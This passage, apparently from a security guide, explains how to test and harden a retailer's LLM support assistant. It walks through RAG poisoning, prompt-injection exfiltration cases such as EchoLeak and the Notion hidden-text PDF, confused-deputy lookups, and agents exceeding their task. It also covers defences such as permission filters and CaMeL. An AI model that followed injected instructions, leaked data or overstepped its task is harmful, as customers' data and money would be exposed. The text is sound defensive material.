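A model upgrade can improve some behaviours and worsen others. In Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber-related requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic also found minor regressions in how Sonnet 5 handled harmful system prompts.

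Providers rewrite their own prompts when this happens. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service. A company that uses the model through the programming interface supplies its own system prompt, so it has to make such changes itself. Because the prompts differ, the provider's results may not apply to the company's product. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with claude.ai's safety instructions than through the interface with no system prompt.

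Replacing the model may take days if the tests run automatically and few prompts depend on the old model. With hundreds of hand-tuned prompts and no tests, it can take longer than the time left before release. A team that wants a new model only to prevent large refunds should compare this work with the effort of adding a limit to the refund function. The limit would still apply after the next change of model.

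### What the provider does with submitted data

Teams usually get their beliefs about how a provider handles data from a sales call, the provider's website or the terms of another product. Someone at the retailer may be sure that the provider deletes all data immediately and never trains on it, without having read the contract for this account.

Unlike the other assumptions, this one is not something the team can test by running the system. As Rescorla says, customers have no real way to check how a service uses the data they send it, so they have to rely on the provider's statements. Even an honest provider can suffer a breach or receive a court order. Rescorla gives the example of a case brought by the New York Times, in which a court ordered OpenAI to disclose more than 20 million chat logs.

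The practitioner can check what the provider has promised by reading the contract and the account's live settings. She records how long the provider keeps data, where it processes it, whether it may train on it and which other companies receive it. She compares this with the captured requests, which show what the application sends. The terms can depend on the model. For example, thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers had to allow 30 days' retention to use Fable. A retailer that had promised its customers immediate deletion would have broken that promise by upgrading to Fable.

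Sending the model less data is often the easiest late change. If the model needs only an order number and a delivery date, the code that assembles the prompt can leave out the customer's address and telephone number. Changing a retention setting may also be quick, if the contract allows it.

Moving to another provider, or to a model on the retailer's own machines, takes far more work, because the developers have to redo everything in the table above. Rescorla considers local models much safer for data, though other companies may still receive it. In his example of software that transcribes medical visits, the transcription company and the supplier of the records system both hold the patient's data even if the model runs locally. Similarly, the retailer's help-desk company would still hold every ticket.

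## Assumptions about retrieved documents and stored memory

The retailer also keeps its own copy of those tickets in the index that the assistant searches. An index usually holds a second copy of the documents, with its own permissions and backups, rather than just pointing to them. Teams commonly assume that everything in the index is trustworthy, that users see only passages they are allowed to read, that embeddings reveal nothing sensitive, and that deleting a document removes its influence.

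### How indexing and retrieval work

The first four steps below happen before anyone asks a question, and the last two happen each time someone does.

1. A loading script reads each document from its source, such as the help-desk software. It often uses an account that can read everything.
2. The script splits the document into passages, perhaps a few hundred words each, because a whole document may cover too many subjects to match one question.
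3. An embedding model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so "broken kettle" ends up close to "my kettle arrived cracked".
4. The script stores the embedding in a vector database, usually with the passage's text and some labels.
5. When a customer asks a question, the application computes an embedding of the question, and the database looks for the passages with the closest embeddings.
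6. The prompt assembly code adds the best few passages to the model's input.

Cosine similarity, (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|), is a common measure of how close a question's embedding *q* is to a passage's embedding *d*. It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. To avoid comparing the question with every passage, many large databases use an HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) index, which links each embedding to its near neighbours so that a search can follow the links towards the question.

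Access rights and source information can disappear at almost any step.

| Step | What can get lost |
|---|---|
| Loading | Permissions, if the script copies only the text |
| Splitting | The title, author and date; a passage that spans two customers' messages also has no single owner |
| Embedding | Everything except meaning, since the numbers contain no owner or permission |
| Searching | The identity of the person asking, if the application sends only the question |
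| Prompt assembly | The source, if every passage goes under one heading |

The practitioner can check for such losses by taking 20 passages from the live index and trying to identify, using only the stored records, which document each came from, who wrote it and who may read it. Any detail missing from those records is also unavailable to a filter that relies on them.

### A trustworthy index

The retailer's index already contains customers' text, so the practitioner needs to know how much harm one customer's text could do. In a poisoning attack, someone adds documents to an index so that the system gives the answer they want.

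According to *TRIS* (2026), a paper on a later defence, PoisonedRAG by Zou and colleagues was the first systematic demonstration of poisoning in systems that combine retrieval with a language model. The attacker only had to be able to add documents. Each document combined a trigger, which made the search find it, with a payload, which made the model give the false answer. In the simplest version, the trigger repeated the question. Five such documents per question were enough for a success rate above 90%. At the retailer, a ticket could begin "How long do I have to return a kettle?" and then say that customers have 365 days. The search would rank the ticket highly because its opening would closely match a customer's question.

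*ToxicRAG* (2026) describes an attack that uses one document per question and presents the false answer as a recent update. The document says the old answer used to be correct, gives a made-up reason for the change and cites supposed authorities. For example, a support ticket might say that the return period used to be 30 days, but that head office extended it after a review in the spring. Such a ticket gives the model no instructions, so a filter that looks for prompt injection may find nothing. The tests used 100 questions per dataset, a simple prompt and four small models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about a large current model in a finished product. They did show that a false document can change the answer without being the top search result.

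Defences against poisoning, like filters for prompt injection, tend to look effective until attackers adapt to them. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems, and 108 of them reported better protection. The defences' developers had almost always done the testing themselves, and only 11 studies let the attacker ask several questions and learn from the answers. In one study without adaptive attacks, a filter caught every attack and wrongly flagged only 1.5% of harmless cases. In a different study, attackers who knew how the system worked got poisoned documents past a detector up to about 96% of the time. A team buying such a filter should ask whether the testers tried to get around it.

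Staff can poison an index as well. Ward and Harguess (2025) point out in *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* that an insider can skip the early stages of an attack, such as finding out how the system works, and that well-meaning staff may upload a compromised document without checking it. So even if only staff can write the passages, the index is less secure than that assumption suggests.

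The practitioner can test the assumption on a copy of the live index. She plants one document with a harmless false answer, then five, and asks the question in 20 wordings. She should count separately how often the search returns a planted document and how often the assistant repeats the false answer, because if the assistant rarely repeats it, that may only mean that the model happened to answer from another passage.

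The retailer could stop indexing tickets and reviews, or it could show each ticket only to the customer who wrote it. That permission check would limit poisoning as well as leaks, because a malicious ticket could affect only its author's conversations. The author could still use it to attack the refund function, but not to mislead other customers.

### Passages the user may read

A search ranks passages by how well they match the question, regardless of who is asking. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested an index shared by several groups with no permission checks. They invented three departments (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each, and sent 300 questions from users in one department about another's documents. Between 98% and 100% of the questions returned at least one passage that the user had no right to see, compared with none when permissions were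 checked.

Arceo and Narsing also tried 90 prompt injections. Without the check, between 62% and 80% of these retrieved another department's data, and none did with it. The check works however clever the prompt is, because the model can't reveal a passage it never received. Arceo and Narsing work for Red Hat and were testing their own system on synthetic documents, so a real company's leakage rate may be very different.

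A team can enforce access rights in four main ways:

- **Separate indexes.** Each group of readers has its own index, and the application searches only the ones the user may read.
- **Filtering before search.** Each passage carries a list of its readers, and the database considers only passages the user may read. Some databases apply this filter during the search.
- **Filtering after search.** The database finds the closest passages, and the application discards those the user may not read.
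- **Checking the source system.** The application asks the system that holds the original documents for the user's current permissions.

Suppose the index holds ten passages and serves two customers, Ana and Ben. Both may read the four help articles, H1 to H4, of which H1 is the returns policy. Only Ana may read her tickets, A1 to A3, and only Ben may read his, B1 to B3. Ana asks about her broken kettle, and the application gives the model the four closest passages. From closest to furthest, the order is B1, A1, B2, B3, H1, A2, H2, A3, H3, H4.

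| Method | What the model receives | Does the index need rebuilding? |
|---|---|---|
| No check | B1, A1, B2, B3 | – |
| Separate indexes | A1, H1, A2, H2 | Yes, though the team can reuse the embeddings if it knows each passage's readers |
| Filtering before search | A1, H1, A2, H2 | No, if each passage already has a list of readers; otherwise the team has to add one to every passage |
| Filtering after search | A1 | No, if the application can look up each passage's readers |
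| Checking the source system | A1, H1, A2, H2 | No, if each passage has the original document's ID |

Without a check, three of the four passages are Ben's. Filtering after search removes them but leaves the model without the returns policy, so Ana may get a bad answer. The application could make up for this by fetching more passages, but in this example it would need seven instead of four. The last method also has to check seven before it finds four that Ana may read.

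Fetching a few extra passages and then filtering them isn't enough in a large index. Arceo and Narsing's application fetched five times as many passages as it needed before filtering. It found all the passages it should have when the index held 100, but only 10% of them at 1,000 and 0.2% at 50,000. The loss may be smaller with real documents, but a team that tests this method on a small sample could easily miss the problem.

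Sources disagree about how safe it is to filter passages after search. Arceo and Narsing found no leaks with this method, but Liu and colleagues cite a study in which it exposed unauthorised passages in 86.1% of queries. The two results probably reflect different events, since a passage can reach the application without reaching the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the method as insufficient alone, because nothing except the filter keeps an unauthorised passage from the model. The application's logs may also record a passage before the filter removes it.

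Permissions copied into an index go out of date. Suppose staff discover that A2 is Ben's ticket, filed under Ana's account by mistake, and correct this in the help-desk software. An index that relies on copied permissions will keep returning A2 to Ana until the loading script next runs. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a customer that accepted this delay after considering how sensitive the documents were. Checking permissions in the source system avoids the delay but makes each answer depend on that system's speed and availability. Microsoft also offers a version for SharePoint, its document storage service, that searches the live documents on the user's behalf and needs no index.

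Separate indexes can use more storage. If Ana and Ben each had a complete index, the help articles would be stored twice, making 14 stored passages instead of ten. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes the general case, in which a passage shared by *m* roles needs *m* copies. The retailer can avoid this duplication by keeping one shared index of articles and a separate index of tickets for each customer, then merging the results of two searches.

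If passages have no list of permitted readers, adding one late may be fairly easy. According to Microsoft's *Drop and rebuild an index in Azure AI Search*, a team can add a field to an index without rebuilding it, but the field stays empty for existing documents until the next data refresh. Until then, a filter that requires a match would hide all those documents, while a filter that lets empty fields through would show them to everyone. Passages that mix two customers' messages are harder to fix, because the team has to split the documents again.

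A language model is a poor substitute for stored permissions. *ARBITER* (2025) tests a system that uses one to enforce access by role. It reports 85% accuracy on synthetic roles and says the system isn't yet ready to deploy. Liu and colleagues note that a simple fixed filter did better in the same tests. A filter on the output can't replace a permission check either. In their own experiment, Liu and colleagues removed any run of eight words that matched a protected document, which completely stopped longer verbatim copying. An attacker with three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one small model, because the model could state them in other words.

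To test access rights, the practitioner puts a unique sentence in a ticket for each of two test customers, then has each customer ask about the other's ticket. She should also send a request with no user identity. According to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search*, early preview versions returned every document if an application supplied its own key but no user token. Microsoft changed this in November 2025. According to the same documentation, the service may not enforce permissions beyond a limit, which for SharePoint is 1,000 entries per file, so a widely shared file is worth testing separately.

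A passage can be unsafe to use even when its permissions are correct. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that an attacker can plant instructions in a document that everyone is allowed to read.

### Embeddings that reveal nothing

A program can sometimes recover part of a text from its embedding, although a team may treat the embedding as anonymous because it looks like meaningless numbers. One such program, Vec2Text, generates a candidate text, compares its embedding with the target embedding, and revises the candidate to bring the two closer.

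*Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) tested Vec2Text on embeddings of deleted records. The paper assumed an attacker who could read the database's files, such as from a stolen backup, but not the original text. The overlap score in the table measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the original wording the tool reproduced in order.

| Source of the embeddings | What the tool recovered |
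|---|---|
| 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people | 25.5% of people's names and 46.4% of places |
| 1,000 invented clinical records | 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses and no dates of birth |
| 100 real intensive-care notes | Almost nothing (overlap below 0.01) |
| Text embedded with an OpenAI model | Almost nothing (overlap 0.02) |

The tool never produced a correct surname from 200 lists of random numbers, so the surnames it recovered were not lucky guesses. The results depend heavily on how well the tool suits the text and the embedding model. After the researchers trained it on similar medical notes and changed how it searched for wording, the overlap for intensive-care notes rose to 0.232 on the records they kept. A team therefore shouldn't rely on today's low recovery rates if its backups will exist for years.

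Chakraborttii and colleagues also claim that an attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the victim used, but their evidence is weaker than the claim. They took 50 texts already recovered from one model's embeddings and showed that these texts also scored as similar to the originals under three other models. They did not recover text from those three models' embeddings, and their test with OpenAI's model mostly failed.

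For many applications, it hardly matters whether an attacker can recover text from embeddings, because the database stores the text beside the embedding and a thief can read it directly. It matters when the team protects embeddings less than text, for example by sending them to an outside search service or keeping them after deleting the documents. The practitioner should find every place that holds embeddings and check that its access rules and retention period match those for the original text. The team can usually change both through configuration.

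Adding random noise to the embeddings is a poor late fix. The smallest amount that Chakraborttii and colleagues tried reduced text recovery on Wikipedia, measured by overlap, from 0.207 to 0.083, but the search then found only 55.8% of the passages it should have. Encryption that preserves the distances between embeddings is more promising, though a team would have to convert every stored embedding. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which this encryption cut recovery from 83 to 12 on a different overlap scale.

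### Deletion that removes everything

When staff delete a ticket from the help-desk software, its passages remain in the index until something deletes them too. The first test is therefore to delete a marked document at the source, wait for the next scheduled update and search for it.

A deleted passage's embedding may still be on disk after searches stop returning the passage. In an HNSW index, removing an embedding would break the links that searches follow, so databases tend to mark it as deleted and leave it out of the results. Chakraborttii and colleagues checked three products for this by loading 5,000 Wikipedia articles and deleting 500.

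| Product | What happened to the deleted embeddings |
|---|---|
| ChromaDB | All 500 were still in the index file |
| FAISS | The type of index they tested has no delete function, so all 500 remained |
| Weaviate | The files grew after deletion, which suggests the embeddings remained, but the researchers could not extract them |

An ordinary customer can't reach these leftovers by asking the assistant questions, but an administrator or anyone who obtains a backup might. Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that marking a record as deleted may not satisfy the right to erasure in European data protection law. Whether it does is a question for the retailer's lawyers.

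Rebuilding the index from the remaining documents removes the deleted embeddings from the live files, but older backups still contain them. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting each user's embeddings and destroying the key when the user asks for deletion, which reduced recovery to zero in their tests. This method protects a backup only if the embeddings in it were already encrypted and no copy of the key survives.

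Memory is harder to clean because it holds conclusions drawn from documents as well as copies of them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes memory among the places where malicious content can persist across sessions. Suppose that in March the assistant retrieves the ticket with the false 365-day policy and repeats the policy to a customer. The application saves the note "Customer has 365 days to return the kettle." In June, staff delete the ticket. In July, the customer asks again, the application finds the note, and the assistant confirms the false policy.

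Searching memory for the ticket's text may not find this note, because the model wrote it in its own words. The note also looks more trustworthy than the ticket did, since the application saved it. If the application later summarises several notes into one, the connection to the ticket becomes even harder to trace.

The practitioner can test for this by planting a marked fact in a document, asking about it, deleting the document and asking again in a new conversation. If the assistant still repeats the fact, the developers can start recording which passages the model had read when it wrote each note. When staff delete a document, a script can then delete or rewrite the notes that depend on it. Older notes will lack this record, but the team can still find the affected ones if its logs show which passages each conversation retrieved. Otherwise it may have to erase all notes from the period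 when the document was in the index. For the retailer's assistant, the main effect would be that some customers have to repeat information they had already given.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that researchers at Aim Labs found a way to take data from Copilot by sending an employee an email, without the employee clicking on anything. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. The attacker plants instructions that make the model find private data and put it in a link's address, which carries the data to the attacker's server.

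The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild.

The design assumed that retrieved text was trustworthy, but an email from a stranger could enter the model's input alongside the company's own files. Even a perfect permission check would have let both through, because the employee was entitled to read the email and the private files. The design also assumed that Copilot's output was safe to display, but the output could include a link that carried data out.

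Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers that May, Information Security Buzz reports, so customers had nothing to install. They also had no code to inspect and couldn't check which of these assumptions the fix addressed. A team with a similar assistant could keep outside emails out of any request that also retrieves private files, and remove links to unfamiliar sites from its answers.

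### Configuration changes, added filters and rebuilds

Late in a project, the amount of work a remedy needs often decides whether it can happen before release.

| Kind of work | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Configuration change | Stop indexing tickets and reviews; update permissions more often; restrict access to index files and backups; switch memory off or set an expiry date for notes |
| Added filter or other new code | Filter by reader before the search; check permissions in the source system; label each passage with who could have written it; remove unfamiliar links from answers; record the passages behind each memory note |
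| Rebuild | Create separate indexes; split documents again where a passage mixes two customers; restore source information that the loading script discarded; clear deleted embeddings from the live files |

Removing the tickets would take only a minute, but the retailer added them because the help articles answered too few questions, and that problem would return. If each ticket passage already carries a customer number, filtering by that number before the search is probably better. Customers would still benefit from their own tickets but could not read each other's, and a poisoned ticket would reach only the customer who wrote it. The developers would also have to delete or check the memory notes that the assistant wrote before the filter existed.

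A team can rebuild the index without taking the assistant offline. Microsoft advises teams to build and test the new index beside the old one, then switch over using an alias, the name the application uses for whichever index is current. Computing the embeddings may take only a night, but the team also has to repeat its quality tests, because the new index can return different passages for the same question. After the switch, the team should delete the old index and any backups it no longer needs, since they still contain what the rebuild was meant to remove.

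## Assumptions about tools, permissions and human approval

A clean index lowers the chance that the model reads a malicious document, but customers can still type whatever they like, and no current model resists every attack. If an attack misleads the model, the harm depends on which tools the model can call and what those tools can do. If the retailer's assistant could only look up delivery dates, an attacker might make it say something false or reveal a date, but could not make it pay a refund.

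The main way to limit this harm is least privilege, which means giving each tool only the permissions its task needs. The support assistant needs a tool that refunds one order belonging to the customer in the conversation, up to an agreed amount, but the live tool accepts any order number and any amount.

Tools range from simple lookups to ones that can run any command on a computer. A tool that accepts any database query exposes everything its account can reach. Late in a project, developers can often keep a broad tool for other software but give the model only a narrow function that calls it, such as "get the delivery date of this order". They should also disconnect any tool left over from a demonstration, which may take only a minute.

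### The confused deputy

An LLM application can easily become a confused deputy, tricked into using its rights for someone who lacks them, because it often reaches other systems through a service account, an account that belongs to a program and not to a person. The support assistant still uses the prototype's service account, which can read every order. Suppose Ben wants to know where Ana lives:

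1. Ben logs in as himself and asks where order 4417 is going. The order is Ana's, but he says it is a present for him.
2. The model calls the order lookup tool with the number 4417.
3. The application sends the query to the database under the service account.
4. The database checks whether the service account may read order 4417. It may, so the database returns the order, including Ana's address.
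5. The model gives Ben the address.

Ben only had to tell an ordinary lie. The database's check worked as designed, but it checked the service account's rights rather than Ben's, because nothing in the query showed that the request came from him. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says more generally that a valid credential may give access to a system without settling which actions are authorised, so security teams must verify whom an agent is acting for.

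*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar flaw in a furniture retailer's chatbot, where a customer might get the chatbot to return someone else's order. The paper suggests asking customers for their own credentials when the model tries to act, or preventing the model from reaching other customers' data during the session.

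### A tool that acts only with the user's rights

Developers may assume that a tool has only the customer's permissions because the customer had to log in. The practitioner can test this with two test customers, as she did with the index. She should also call the tool directly as one customer with the other's order number, because in a conversation the model may refuse the request even though the tool would return the order.

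The smallest fix is for the application to add the customer's number to every tool call, and for the tool to reject requests for anyone else's orders. The number has to come from the login session, because if the model supplies it, Ben can get the model to supply Ana's. This fix usually takes a few lines of code per tool. Running each query with the customer's own database rights is safer still, because then a tool that someone forgot to change can't expose other people's orders. But the developers would have to rewrite the assistant's queries.

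Neither fix stops an attacker from misusing the victim's own rights. A malicious document could still make Ana's assistant cancel her orders. The fixes limit the harm to one customer, which is a large improvement for a shop. Limiting harm to one user helps less with an email assistant, because that user has the right to read a whole mailbox.

### A read-only tool that leaks data

To read from an outside server, a search or lookup tool has to send it a request, and the request can carry data. Teams may still leave these tools out of a security review because the tools change nothing. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) counts any web request as a possible way for data to leave, including a request to load an image, as well as any link a user might click.

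Willison (2026) has collected examples on his weblog, including an attack that Abi Raghuram reported in September 2025 on the AI agent in Notion, a program for shared notes and documents. A PDF contained instructions, hidden in white text, for the agent to collect clients' names and revenue, put them into a web address and search for that address. The search tool accepted addresses as well as ordinary queries, so the attacker's server would receive the data.

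Anthropic had designed a page-reading tool for Claude with this danger in mind. To prevent the model from making up an address containing private data, the tool opened only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to find the user's profile by following the letters of their name, so each request gave the site one more letter. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

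Messages that stay inside a company can also leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and the email could contain images that sent data to an outside server when the user opened it. Lists of permitted sites can also fail to prevent leaks. Salesforce's list for its agent included an expired domain, which security researchers registered and used to receive customer data.

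The practitioner should therefore list every outside address that the tools and the user's interface can contact, and check who owns each one. She can put a marked string in a private test record, tell the model to include it in a search query, a link and an image URL, and watch the outgoing traffic. Blocking requests to unlisted addresses and removing images from answers are usually small changes. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT now limits outgoing requests in a similar way, but it does not stop injected text from making an answer wrong. Willison likes this approach because fixed rules do the blocking, whereas an attacker can mislead a model that decides what to block.

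### Two rules about dangerous combinations

Willison says that if an agent has all three properties in his lethal trifecta (June 2025), an attacker can easily trick it into finding private data and sending it to the attacker. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) also lists three properties, and says agents must have "no more than two" of them within a session.

| | Willison's lethal trifecta | Meta's Rule of Two |
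|---|---|---|
| Input | Exposure to untrusted content | [A] Can process untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Access to private data | [B] Can have access to sensitive systems or private data |
| Effect | Can "externally communicate in a way that could be used to steal your data" | [C] Can change state or communicate externally |
| If an agent has all three | Remove one | Start a new session with fresh context, or have a person or another reliable check supervise the agent |

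Meta intends its rule to apply until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. The rule is broader than Willison's, which is only about stealing data. Meta's rule also covers a wrongful refund, which changes state but steals no data. The support assistant reads customers' tickets, can see orders and pays refunds, so under Meta's rule it shouldn't act unsupervised. The refund function can provide that supervision instead of a person if it reliably checks who owns the order and how much it may pay.

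### An assistant that only drafts replies

Suppose an assistant reads a person's email and drafts replies, but only the person can send them. The assistant reads untrusted text, because anyone can email the person, and it has access to private data in the mailbox. Under both rules, the verdict then depends on whether the assistant has the third property.

A plain-text draft passes Willison's rule because no data can leave until the user sends it. If the mail program loads images when the user opens the draft, the assistant has all three properties and fails. Saving a draft arguably changes state under Meta's rule, but Meta clearly doesn't intend this reading. In its own example, an assistant with properties A and B may send an email once a person has validated the draft. The plain-text version therefore passes both rules.

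An email assistant that drafts replies for the user to send can still leak data. An attacker could email a question with hidden instructions to search the mailbox for something valuable and add it to the reply in invisible characters. The user would then read a harmless-looking draft and send it to the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a vigilant user might miss this. Restricting replies to coworkers would stop data from leaving the company, but the hidden instructions could still produce a draft that asks a coworker to approve something dangerous.

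The team can easily remove images and invisible characters from drafts and have ordinary code set the recipient. It can also limit the drafting tool to reading the conversation the user is answering. The tool then can't read most of the private data, but the assistant loses the ability to answer from other emails, which may have been the reason for building it.

### Objections to the two rules

An agent with only two of the properties in Meta's rule can still cause harm. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reports that the rule's diagram labelled every overlap of two properties "Safe". But if an agent reads public reviews and posts replies in a retailer's name, a malicious review could make it insult customers, even though it has no private data. Meta qualifies the rule in its text, which says that the rule targets only the most severe consequences of prompt injection, doesn't protect against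 agents' mistakes or excessive permissions, and supplements least privilege.

Meta's use of sessions causes another problem for systems with memory, because a new session does not start with fresh context if the application loads old notes into it. The practitioner should treat memory as untrusted input if untrusted text could have influenced it.

Some people may find the rules too strict. Meta concedes that some useful agents need all three properties and run in the background, where waiting for a person is disruptive. Better defences might also make such agents safe enough. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside test of auto mode, in which a classifier reviews a coding agent's actions and blocks risky ones. None of 720 attempts, ten in each of 72 scenarios, succeeded against three Claude models. The testers had developed the attacks against an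 older Claude model, so the result is weaker evidence about attackers who adapt to the current ones. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that auto mode could stop an agent from following a software package's instructions to run an innocent-sounding download program that steals data.

### A person who will catch a bad action

Teams often rely on human approval when an agent needs all three properties. Three experiments from 2026 measured how often people refuse a bad action.

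| Experiment | Participants | How permission worked | Bad actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers on a coding task | Ordinary prompts, one of them dangerous | 13.6% |
| Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* | 80 volunteers, 20 for each type of prompt | Short description | 45.0% |
| | | Exact details of the action | 56.7% |
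| | | Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 67.5% |
| | | The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 75.8% |
| Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | 113 people from outside the software industry | Approval of every action | 59.6% |
| | | Approval of actions that a model had flagged | 53.9% |
| | | Rules that participants wrote in advance | 39.6% |

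Anthropic's figure is probably the closest to everyday work, because the testers saw one dangerous request among many routine ones. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half the requests were unsafe, which would make most people more careful. Anthropic's testers also got worse as a session went on, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

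The study favours Anthropic's own product, auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful. But Anthropic reports that its real users approve 97% of individual requests, while they reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. Plans come up less often and describe a whole piece of work, so people may find them easier to judge.

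Hossain and colleagues give an example of a request that a reviewer can't judge on its own. A user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden text in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the detailed invoices into a file named report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, so the reviewer can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

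Adding information helped, but it also slowed people down. With the clearest prompt, the median decision took 33 seconds, about twice as long as with the short description, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. It is uncertain whether rearranging the log helped, because the estimate is also compatible with no effect. The experiment also gave participants correct facts, which in practice would have to come from monitoring software. In a separate test, that software found 89.2% of violations.

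Yan studied an agent that exceeded its task with no attacker involved, for example by reading bank transactions to help plan a trip. A model correctly flagged all seven such actions for review, but participants stopped only about half of them. Those who could set rules in advance chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw.

Reports from ordinary use support this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched approval off, and in 31 the prompt did not tell them what they needed to know. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, so a team shouldn't treat a high approval rate as a sign of trust.

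None of these studies looked at trained refund reviewers, so the retailer has to measure its own. It can slip test requests into the approval queue, with payment disabled, and count how many the staff reject. It can also improve the approval request late in the project without changing the agent. The screen should show who owns the order, the exact amount and the customer text that the model had read, taken from the application's records and not from the model's description. The application should ask for approval again if any detail changes afterwards. Staff are more likely to read a request if they see one only for large or unusual refunds.

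### Three design patterns

Human approval stops an attack only if someone notices it, but a suitable design can prevent the attack from causing certain actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six design patterns that follow this principle to different degrees.

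In the action-selector pattern, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. If a customer asks for a refund, the model can choose only "show the refund form for this customer's last order". The customer completes the form on the website, which checks their rights as usual. A malicious ticket can't affect the choice because the model doesn't read tickets. The model also can't answer a question about the returns policy in its own words.

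In plan-then-execute, the model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to her boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can change what the email says, but can't add a recipient or another action. The pattern works badly when the right next step depends on what the agent finds.

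The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name, and the privileged model can use that name in a tool call without seeing the answer.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends the dual LLM pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in restricted Python. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and uses the quarantined model to extract information where necessary. The interpreter labels each value with its source and permitted uses, and can check these labels against a security policy before a tool call.

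Suppose a user asks the system to email her accountant the total of the latest invoice. The program finds the invoice, has the quarantined model read the total, and sends it to the accountant's address. Instructions hidden in the invoice can make the total wrong but can't add a second recipient. If the program had taken the accountant's address from an email, a policy could block the message because an outsider might have written that address.

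CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. That is reasonable for a personal email assistant, but the retailer's refund function would still have to check who owns each order, because customers there may be the attackers.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others, using 949 attacks for each model and design. They also built an extension, multi-CaMeL.

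| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the average improvement comes from two older models. CaMeL had no successful attacks to prevent with GPT-5.5, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt might still succeed against it.

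All the attacks that got through CaMeL passed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a database agent returned a list of job applicants that contained a malicious instruction. The coordinating agent pasted the list into its request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an attacker. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data through separate channels.

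On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. The developers also had to document the exact format of each tool's output, because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any results.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without security policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) did the same but reported less favourable results, with 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeding against one model. With policies switched on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness collapsed. The two results without policies probably differ partly because CaMeL then protects the sequence of actions but not the values inside them, so the result depends heavily on which attacks the testers choose.

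### Successors to CaMeL

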